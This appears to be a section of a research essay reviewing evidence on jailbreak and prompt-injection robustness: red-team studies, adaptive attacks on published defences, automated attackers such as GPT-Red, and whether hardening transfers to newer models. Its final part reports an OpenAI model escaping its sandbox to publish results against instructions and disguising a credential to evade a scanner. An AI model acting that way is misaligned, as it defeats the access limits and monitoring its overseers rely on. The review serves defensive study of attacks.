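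The training had no measurable effect on how often the classifier failed when no one was attacking it. In a test on 100,033 ordinary story excerpts, the classifier missed two of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training. With so few failures, only a very large change would have shown up.

Four months later, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Redwood Research wrote that its first announcement had been too positive. A member of the team had since spent about 40 minutes constructing a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, low enough to let it through. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline and only hinted at injuries, because their instructions rewarded the lowest possible score. The training data therefore included few examples of the worst failures. A company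 whose attackers mostly want rude stories would have a similar gap in its training data.

Redwood also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier becoming wary of telltale signs of the contractors' writing, without getting much better at recognising injuries. The contractors had reused a few simple tactics, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. Redwood thought frequent small updates might have forced the contractors to find new tactics. It did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because its models were small and had not learned to catch the kind of attack they were trained on. At an ordinary threshold, the classifier let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted attacks held back for testing.

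### From one message to a conversation

Spreading an attack over several messages is a larger change of method. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defences, all built on the same small Llama 3 model. Up to three people attempted each of 240 harmful requests in an ordinary chat window, and each person had half an hour per request. The researchers compared their results with those of six automatic single-message attacks, which they counted as successful on a request if any of the six worked.

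| Defence | Any of six automatic attacks | Human conversations |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (its developers' own tests) | 70.4% |

RR and LAT look almost equally good in the first column, but the red-teamers beat LAT far more often than RR. Successful attacks took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and 92% of them needed more than one message. Li and colleagues excluded defences designed around a particular attack, so all four had general designs. Even a general defence may not transfer to attacks that use several messages if it has only been tested on single messages.

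The gap between the red-teamers and the programs can't all be due to the extra messages, because the red-teamers also had human judgement and a different budget, and were probably more skilled than most users. *MultiBreak* (2026) separates these factors a little better by using single prompts and conversations that pursue the same harmful aims, and the conversations still exposed more weaknesses. Training also improved the defender from *MAGIC* much less against conversations than against single messages. An automatic attacker with ten strategies for each harmful request found at least one that worked 94.9% of the time before training and 85.4% afterwards.

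Li and colleagues' red-teamers were less successful at recovering dangerous biology knowledge from a model that had undergone unlearning than they were with general requests. The half-hour limit proved too short, so the researchers removed it and stopped the experiment after 240 hours of work in total. The red-teamers still outperformed all six automatic attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points. They had no technical background in biosecurity, and the researchers suspect that such attacks may require one. If so, a defence that withstands people who are skilled only at jailbreaking may give a false sense of safety about biology, where failure would do the most harm.

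### Attackers who can practise on the defence

The designs differ in how new the test attacks were, and also in whether the attackers could try things out on the hardened system.

| Study | What was new in the test | Result | Practice on the hardened system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | Later public jailbreaks | Misses cut from 4% to 0.3% | No |
| Piet and colleagues | Two unfamiliar automatic attacks | 10% and 14% caught | No |
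| Peng and colleagues | Variants of known types | Success cut more than 15-fold | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Five automatic attacks | Success cut by a factor of 1.4 to 3.9 | Yes |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Fresh human attacks with familiar tools | Time to success doubled | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Human conversations | 52% to 88% success | Yes |

The biggest improvements, of more than tenfold, came in tests where the attacks could not adapt to the defence. When attackers could practise against it, the typical improvement was about twofold. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and attacks, but it matches the results for image classifiers and Go programs. A twofold improvement is useful against spam because it doubles the attacker's costs. But an increase from 20 minutes to 44 would hardly delay a group prepared to spend months on a weapon.

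A developer also can't tell whether the next attack will be a variant of an old one or something quite different. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, built monitors to tell the two apart as attacks arrive. One compares the model's internal representation of each attack prompt with those of every known attack method. It raises an alarm when three checks in a row find that no single known method explains the last ten prompts. It detected 46% of unfamiliar methods, and a second monitor, which uses the whole history of prompts, detected 65%. Adding either monitor to an existing filter raised the share of successful jailbreaks sent for stricter review by 7 to 10 percentage points.

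The researchers proved that their first monitor quickly becomes reliable as it uses more prompts, if the new method is well separated from all the known ones. A defence trained on old jailbreaks is probably also most likely to miss such methods, so the monitor and the defence could complement each other. But the monitor needs 12 prompts from a new method before it can assess that method without interference from earlier attacks. That may be soon enough to interrupt a long project, but too late to stop an attacker who needs only one answer.

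## Experiments that give the attacker more skill or computing power

In the language-model experiments so far, the attackers were mostly general-purpose programs or contractors with limited time. Premise 4 concerns how the same defence performs against a much stronger attacker. Researchers can test this by keeping the defence fixed and giving the attacker better methods, more attempts or a more capable model.

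### Twelve published defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some are meant to stop jailbreaks and others *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI *agent* will read. An agent is a model that can act for its user, for example by sending messages or deleting files. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and usually the victim in a prompt injection.

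Three of the defences change the model's instructions, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Three train the model on known attacks, and four add a separate detector. The last two depend on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

The researchers chose whichever attack they thought most likely to beat each defence. One attacker was a language model that made five attempts per session, received the response and a score after each, and learned from 32 sessions per target. Another was a search program that kept a pool of promising attacks, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve them, and queried the defended system up to 800 times. A third method used the target's internal numbers to find effective text. The team also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

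Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The attacker that learned from its sessions succeeded on 100% of harmful requests against Circuit Breakers, a method of training models to resist jailbreaks. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, reportedly failed against 2% of a standard set of fixed attacks, but the search program beat it 96% of the time.

MetaSecAlign is a hardened version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers tested both, so comparing them is also a good way to measure transfer. Hardening cut the success rate of a fixed attack sevenfold, from 35% to 5%. It cut the search program's success rate only from 100% to 96%, but raised the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37. This increase of about 2.6 times is close to the twofold improvement typical of the earlier experiments in which attackers could practise.

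*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) later found a smaller difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. The most effective fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most effective adaptive attack 41.8%, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 points. Both experiments used small models and different attacks, so they don't contradict the higher figures, but they suggest that the size of the drop in protection depends a lot on how hard the attacker tries.

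The human contestants beat every challenge, even though nobody had told them which systems had defences. But nearly all their attempts failed. On some challenges with GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, only 0.2% or 0.3% of submissions worked. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have thought those systems were almost secure.

At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the contest shared with the search program, while the program succeeded on 69%. But the program had one run per scenario, and the contestants often made hundreds of attempts. The best contestant who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. The contest supports early release in one respect, because a large and varied crowd found attacks that a good program missed. The prize money was twice RAND's upper limit for an OC2 operation and a fiftieth of the limit for OC3, not counting the contestants'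 time.

### Which defences held up best

For seven of the defences, Nasr and colleagues tested the same search attack on several underlying models. The figures for Protect AI leave out some attack tasks that the defence made impossible.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
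| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

PIGuard, a detector, was the best defence on Gemini, but with it the system completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. MELON and PIGuard did equally well against the fixed attack but differed by 18 points against the search attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a defence, so it couldn't have helped a developer choose between the defences.

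The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of defence. GPT-5 Mini with no added defence resisted the search attack better than Gemini did with any defence except PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe the attack would have beaten GPT-5 Mini too with a larger budget.

The results may not apply directly to the systems that companies run. Most of the 12 defences came from research papers, and the researchers who tested them gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. Their search program also had access to a detector's confidence scores, which an outsider normally doesn't. A company can also combine several layers of defence.

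On the other hand, Model Armor is a commercial Google product, and it did no better than most of the academic detectors. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with their default protections, and an adaptive attacker extracted every planted secret from all three. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Davies's team found that strong deployed safeguards can still take experts hours to break, so they are probably better than the academic ones but still not secure.

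The 2026 evaluation tested nine set-ups, and every one that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one defence that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. A filter like this can work when the defender knows exactly what must not get out, such as a password. It would be much harder to write one for dangerous advice about biology, which can be worded in many ways.

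Some other designs prevent anything an agent reads from changing its plan. Nasr and colleagues left these out because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, but noted that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), it is unknown whether defences that check an agent's actions would survive a strong attacker who had optimised against them. If they do, their protection won't have come from a stock of past attacks, and early release will have contributed little to it.

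### Attackers more capable than their target

Attackers also improve when a better model helps them. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured this across more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. It is an expanded version of the 500-pair study mentioned earlier. The researchers removed the refusal training from 22 open models and used them to attack 29 targets with four automatic attacks that imitate human tactics. Each attack had up to 25 tries at a harmful request, and the researchers kept the result of the most successful attack for each pair.

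They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They then converted scores and success rates to *log-odds*, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), so that an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. The *capability gap* is

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and the fitted curve for a typical target is

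logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When attacker and target are equally capable, the formula gives a success rate of 31%. Against a target that scores 50%, an attacker scoring 30% would succeed about 9% of the time, and one scoring 62%, like the strongest attacker in the experiment, would succeed about 51% of the time. The target and its safeguards are the same in both cases. A developer who had faced only the weaker attacker would have seen the model resist about nine requests in ten.

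The curve therefore predicts that an unchanged model becomes less secure as better attacking models appear. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out. Anyone with access to a model much more capable than the target has a similar advantage, which is a particular problem for older and cheaper products. The curve also predicts that a fixed attacker, such as a person without AI help, will do worse as targets improve. Hobbyists would then expose fewer of a model's flaws, while people with better attacking models could still find them.

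Four early Llama models are exceptions, resisting much stronger attackers far better than their exam scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the Llama 2 models refuse too readily and that Llama 3 8B had adversarial training. Their resistance is some of the best evidence that hardening can protect against a more capable attacker, although it may be specific to the four attacks in the experiment. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

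Jailbreaking skill correlated more strongly with exam scores in subjects such as psychology than with scores in science and engineering. This doesn't show causation, but a capable AI attacker could supply the jailbreaking skill that a group of weapons experts may lack.

More recent models show a similar pattern. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), several models attacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon using the same prepared set of strategies. The more capable attackers did better, partly because they made their instructions look more like a natural part of the user's task.

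### What it costs to break a model

A success rate doesn't show how many resources an attack required. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured attacks by the number of arithmetic operations they required. Their main measure, C@0.5, is the average number of operations per harmful request by the time the attack has worked on half of the requests. If the attack doesn't reach half within its limit of ten queries, C@0.5 is counted as infinite. They also calculated how much success an attacker gains per unit of computing, which distinguishes attacks that never reach the halfway point from one another.

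On the base version of Tulu 3, a model without safety training, three attacks all succeeded on 100% of requests within ten queries. Putting the request into ready-made templates took 9.2 trillion operations to reach a 50% success rate. PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the prompt, took 11.2 trillion, and GCG took 59.3 trillion. Comparing only the final success rates would miss this difference and make the three attacks look equally dangerous.

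Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a version that had extra safety training.

| Attack | Success in ten queries, before | Success in ten queries, after | C@0.5 before (trillions) | C@0.5 after (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| GCG | 36% | 67% | Infinite | 189.0 |

The safety training increased the computing power needed for PAIR by 43% and for the template attack by 16%, but it made GCG almost twice as successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute GCG's improvement to the training examples, which were in ordinary language and so unlike the strings GCG produces. With little computing power, PAIR did better against the safety-trained model than against the original. It did worse only when the attacker used more, so a test at a single level of computing power could have favoured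 either model.

The results also depended on the type of harm. Under the template attack, the safety-trained model took about five times as much computing to break on harassment as on cybercrime. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, attackers had more success per unit of computing after the training than before it. The researchers think the training data probably covered some harms much better than others.

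All these amounts of computation are small in absolute terms. Running GCG on 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. An attacker at OC2 could easily use several times as much computing power.

The measure includes the computing needed to run the target, so a larger model scores as harder to attack even if the attack succeeds after the same number of tries. Someone attacking a company's online service would pay the company's prices instead, and might worry more about losing an account. None of the three attacks adapted to the defence, so the computing an attacker really needs is probably less than measured. Knowing that amount also doesn't show a developer what to fix. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit quite different weaknesses.

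### Building a strong attacker in-house

A company can test its model against a strong attacker by building one. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack the agent in its Atlas web browser. The attacker tests each prompt injection in a simulator, reads how the agent reasoned and acted, and revises the attack before submitting it. Seeing the agent's reasoning gives it an advantage that even a well-funded outsider would lack.

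The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a malicious email led it to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI still expects that prompt injection, like online fraud, will never be completely solved.

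Its successor came seven months later. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker from GPT-5.5 against many defending models, which learned at the same time. This took about as much computing power as the later stages of training for OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that, in scenarios from the public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the attacker found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Less than a year earlier, the human contestants in Nasr and colleagues' contest had beaten the search program, though the two comparisons count human success differently.

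Panfilov and colleagues had warned that special training might make a model a much better attacker than its exam scores suggest. GPT-Red seems to be an example, since it outperformed the GPT-5.5 model it started from on the harder tasks.

Wallace and colleagues also tested directly whether defending models learn more from a stronger attacker. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model, the same kind of model allowed to practise on the defender, and an attacker that kept learning. On tests outside the training set, the defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. Early release mostly exposes a model to attackers more like the first two, although a large public also brings variety.

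An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks, while one trained against many different defenders learned to look for each one's particular weaknesses.

The team tested whether training GPT-5.6 on weak attacks would protect it against strong ones. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. In this test and others with unfamiliar tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the attacks. So training on weaker attacks gave partial protection against stronger ones. But both halves came from the same very strong attacker, and training on an expert's less successful attacks may protect a model much more than training on a hobbyist's best ones.

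GPT-Red's own attacks on the new model worked less than 4% of the time in the contest scenarios, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's *direct* prompt injections, which arrive in the chat. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The hardened KataGo also beat every adversary it had trained against, then lost most of its games to a newly trained one. A fairer test of GPT-5.6 would use an attacker trained specifically to beat it, perhaps one of the stronger versions of GPT-Red that OpenAI plans to build.

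### What simulation leaves for early release to do

Simulated attackers weaken the case for early release because they can find many of the flaws that public use would reveal, in private and before anyone is harmed. They can also search with far more skill than most members of the public. OpenAI presents its automated attacker as a way to find problems before someone exploits them.

But people still have to decide what the simulated attacker should try to do. GPT-Red's developers gave it its goals and settings, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that humans may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it wouldn't. With GPT-3, OpenAI prepared for disinformation but found spam, which a simulation designed in advance would have missed. Real use may therefore be more valuable for discovering unexpected kinds of misuse than for supplying more attacks of a known kind.

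GPT-Red's own training was also uneven, covering prompt injection much more thoroughly than long conversations or jailbreaks that ask for forbidden content. Those jailbreaks are the attacks that matter most for biological and chemical weapons, so OpenAI's best results so far concern a different danger.

A weak simulated attacker can also give false reassurance. *RAISED* (2026) tried an adaptive attack on its own defence against prompt injection, but for most combinations of model and defence the attacking program never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. A company whose simulated attacker finds nothing likewise can't tell whether its system is robust or the attacker is weak, so it should check that the attacker can beat other systems of similar strength.

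Prize contests are an intermediate option because they let companies collect attacks from skilled people without waiting for criminals to attack. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan AI ran its prompt-injection contest repeatedly between late 2025 and August 2026, and later opened a three-week public competition with large prizes for attacks on agents as customers use them. The organisers of the earlier contest gave each participating company the full data on attacks against its own models, and shared the complete data set with government institutes in Britain and the United States. However, an attacker who expects to earn more from a secret jailbreak than from a prize has little reason to enter.

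## Whether hardening carries over to more capable models

In most of these experiments, the attacker changed while the defended model stayed the same. But developers also replace their models, sometimes every few months, so premise 4 holds only if their fixes carry over to the new models too.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguishes safeguards that change a model's weights or training from those that operate outside the model, such as classifiers and user monitoring. A developer also keeps its records of past attacks, its testing tools and its staff. Some of these carry over to a new model much better than others.

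### What a developer can carry forward

Hardened weights are the least likely to carry over. A developer that trains its next model from scratch discards them and has to repeat the safety training. One that trains the old model further may undo some of the protection, as happened when Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues retrained an image classifier on a second kind of attack.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found something similar in three Anthropic models. Franco ran two automated attacks on each model, using the same 7,826 harmful requests. One attack rewrites a request once in persuasive terms, and the other, a tree search, rewrites it repeatedly, building on the most promising versions. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, all from different companies, classified the answer as harmful.

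| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, child-safety requests only | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Share of attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models and the least robust overall. Persuasion worked about 18 times as often on it as on Fable 5, although its protection on child-safety requests improved. Fable 5 did better partly because it sometimes didn't reply. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at fairly similar rates on all three models, but the gap in persuasion remained. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer and possibly stronger attacking model, which could explain some of the rise in successful persuasion but not the improvement on child safety.

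Records of past attacks stay useful for much longer. They are mostly text, so a developer can run them against any new model and train on whatever still works. Franco also tried old tricks such as ciphers, encodings and stock role-play, with almost 47,000 attempts on each model. They succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Franco thinks safety training has largely fixed these well-documented weaknesses, which is what we would expect for known attacks if the case for early deployment is right.

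Developers can also put an existing safety classifier in front of a new model, but the classifier keeps its weaknesses. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026), the strongest known jailbreak against deployed classifiers evaded them almost perfectly across the protected Claude models in the study. A small classifier may also fail to interpret a disguised request that a more capable model can follow.

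Developers can easily keep their testing tools, but old tests may not predict how a new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of forecasting misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. One used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other, *deployment simulation*, took a representative sample of conversations with the previous model and had the new model write the next reply. For kinds of forbidden content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the prompts from past failures predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance, while the simulation predicted it 92% of the time.

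The simulation can also miss rare failures, since one that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues also warn against assuming that the method will still work if models' capabilities change suddenly. They found that a model asked to spot tests recognised at least 98.9% of conventional ones, but mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. If models behave better when they recognise a test, conventional tests could make a new model look safer than it is.

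Monitoring software carries over to more capable models, though developers design it around the behaviour of earlier ones. Staff experience should last as long as the staff stay, but people can misjudge a danger they haven't met before. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, 2026 to agents using an improvised message board to move through a network. On-call staff underestimated the problem and decided not to stop the evaluation. Weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

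### Size with and without adversarial training

If models became harder to attack just by getting bigger, developers would have less need to carry hardening forward. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), using models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters (weights). Most of their tasks were classification, such as recognising spam or deciding whether a film review is positive, because this makes it obvious whether an attack has worked. They counted an attack as successful only if the model was right before it and wrong after it. The attacks added text to the end of the input, either chosen at random or found by a search program such as GCG.

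Among models without safety training, larger ones resisted attacks better on only some tasks. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the task of judging which of two words was longer.

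Two studies of other attacks also disagree about whether larger models are more robust. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) argues from theory and tests on 21 models that larger models better withstand tampering with prompts that teach them a task through examples. The link held only among models that could do the task well to begin with. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) found no significant relation between size and robustness in ten leading models (a correlation of −0.12). A multi-message attack published eight months before those models came out still worked on 83.9% of harmful requests. But letting the same model reason for longer made it much more robust.

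Adversarial training worked at every model size in Howe and colleagues' experiments. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, though each round took more computing power. A developer with a limited stock of attacks may therefore get more protection by using them to train a larger model.

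Howe and colleagues then tested the hardened models on attacks that they hadn't trained against.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, text at the end | BEAST, a weaker search | Strong protection | Strong protection |
| Random text at the end | GCG, text at the end | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% | Less benefit |
| GCG, text at the end | GCG, text inserted near the end | Slow improvement, sometimes none | Most of the protection carried over |
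| GCG, text at the end | GCG, text at the start | No reliable protection | No reliable protection |

Larger models were much more robust than smaller ones when the attacker's text moved from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through. This is some of the best evidence for premise 4, since the same training protected larger models against a wider set of attacks. The benefit of size disappeared when the text moved to the beginning, which most people would consider a small change.

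The random-text test most resembles early deployment, because the developer trains against a crude attack and then faces a strong one. In this test, the larger models gained less than the smaller ones. Howe and colleagues suspect that the larger models needed more sophisticated defences to improve further, and that they learned little about those from random text.

Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, and most are classifiers rather than chatbots. Qwen2.5 chat models did get steadily harder to jailbreak with size, but their developer had given them safety training. Howe and colleagues think this safety training explains the trend, since larger models learn more from each example.

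### The race between attack and defence

More computing power helps both sides. For each model size, Howe and colleagues compared the computing spent on adversarial training, D, with the computing an attacker needed for a 2% success rate, A. The lines they fitted have the form

A = c × D^s

where c is a constant and s was below 1 at every size tested. If s were 0.5, for example, four times as much training would only double the attacker's cost, and an attacker whose budget had also grown fourfold would come out ahead. The defender did even worse when the attack in the test differed from the one in training.

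The lines for larger models were more favourable to the defender. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more resources than defending it, but this extrapolates well beyond the model sizes in the experiment.

Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, discussed earlier results from the project in a 2024 talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* He asked whether the first models able to cause serious large-scale harm would still fall for relatively simple jailbreaks, and thought the answer was far from obvious. Thousands of papers had failed to make AI systems robust, but other problems had also resisted a decade of research before more data and computing power largely solved them.

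Gleave thought size alone was a very inefficient defence. Bigger models were somewhat harder to exploit but also worth more to an attacker, so the balance between attacker and defender hardly changed. He was more hopeful about adversarial training, although it needed orders of magnitude more computing than the attacks it stopped. Leading developers can afford far more of it than a nonprofit can. They also do the training only once, whereas the attacker in these experiments has to run a new search for every input. A universal jailbreak removes that advantage, because its author can reuse it or post it for others with almost no extra effort.

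He also expected some kinds of jailbreak to keep working better than others as models improve. A model with a better grasp of language should be able to learn to ignore a meaningless string of text. Jailbreaks that work like social engineering, by drawing the model into a role, might become more effective as models learn subtler associations from their training data. Franco's results on persuasion fit this worry, but they cover only one release, which is too few to show a trend.

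### Capability or effort

Davies's team at AISI has not found greater intelligence to be the main reason models have become harder to break. He says people once expected smarter models to understand their situation well enough to refuse harmful requests, however users disguised them. He compared models' robustness in a contest run with Gray Swan AI to their scores on GPQA, an exam of difficult science questions. More capable models did slightly better in the contest, but capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). His team also measured a much larger gain, a roughly 40-fold rise in the time needed to break a model, which Davies attributes to targeted work by companies, such as separate classifiers and extra training.

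A single model took far longer to break on biological misuse than on other harmful requests. Capability also can't explain that difference, so it must come from how well the company protected each subject. His team took between about 30 minutes and five hours to break the latest models from different companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a similar divide in July 2026, when two of four leading models were broken for under $300 each and the other two withstood the attacks.

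Panfilov and colleagues found that the target's capability had a larger effect when the attacker was an AI model of fixed ability. The two findings are compatible if smarter targets are harder to break mainly for weaker attacking models, while skilled people can adjust. GPQA scores are only a rough measure of capability, as Davies acknowledges.

If effort matters more than capability, developers can't count on a new model being safer just because it is more capable. But they can repeat the effort for each model, and the tools and data from earlier rounds should reduce the work. Early release may help by showing developers where to focus their effort, although Davies's examples suggest that decisions about which harms matter most were at least as important.

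Elaborate jailbreaks often make a model worse at its task, so an attacker may get an answer that is harmful but wrong. This accidental protection is already weakening as models become more capable. Zhu and colleagues measured the loss in performance from 28 jailbreaks on five sets of test questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it reasoned at maximum length. A company whose earlier models gave jailbreakers poor answers therefore can't assume that its later models will too, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss in their safety arguments.

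### An old jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In May 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI reported that a jailbreak for one model worked unchanged on its successor (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but a jailbreak written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media succeeded on 100% of the requests and took about 15 minutes of work. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

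This is weaker evidence against premise 4 than it first appears. Hardening can fail to transfer only if somebody hardened the earlier model, and nothing in the FAR.AI report indicates that DeepSeek ever fixed V3.2 against this jailbreak. Struppek and colleagues write that updates to the safeguards, "if any", had not dealt with it. DeepSeek's earlier record also points to a lack of hardening. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, and that all 50 worked.

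Premise 3, that the developer finds and fixes each weakness, is therefore more likely to be the one that fails. The jailbreak was public and DeepSeek had a chance to fix it in a new model, but the weakness remained. Early release lets a company learn from attacks, and the case for it fails if the company doesn't learn from them.

To show that hardening failed to transfer, researchers would need to find an attack that stopped working on the old model but worked again on the new one. Persuasion on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 comes closer to this, but the attacking model also changed. The DeepSeek test does show that attacks can survive a new generation without any effort from attackers, and that a model's refusal of every plain request is weak evidence of how it will handle a disguised one.

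Open weights also make the consequences last longer, because DeepSeek can't recall the copies of V4-Pro that people have already downloaded, even if it improves its next model.

### OpenAI's long-running model

More capable models can also fail in ways that earlier ones never did. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. After giving some employees monitored access to the model, OpenAI saw behaviour that its existing tests had missed.

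In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a flaw in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up at this point. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in later record attempts.

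In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. When a scanner blocked it for using a login credential, the model disguised the credential to get past it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, and OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work and can pause it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. The company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention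 of the safeguards.

OpenAI concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", and there is a good case for that. The company found the failures while few people had access and the known damage was small, and fixed them before expanding access. It also reports that improving the model on the new tests made it behave better in real use, so the lessons from the incidents carried over to the same model's later work.

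The case gives less support to the argument for letting low-stakes adversaries attack a released product. The model ran only inside the company, and nobody was trying to make it misbehave. The developer's own staff found the problem by monitoring the model closely.

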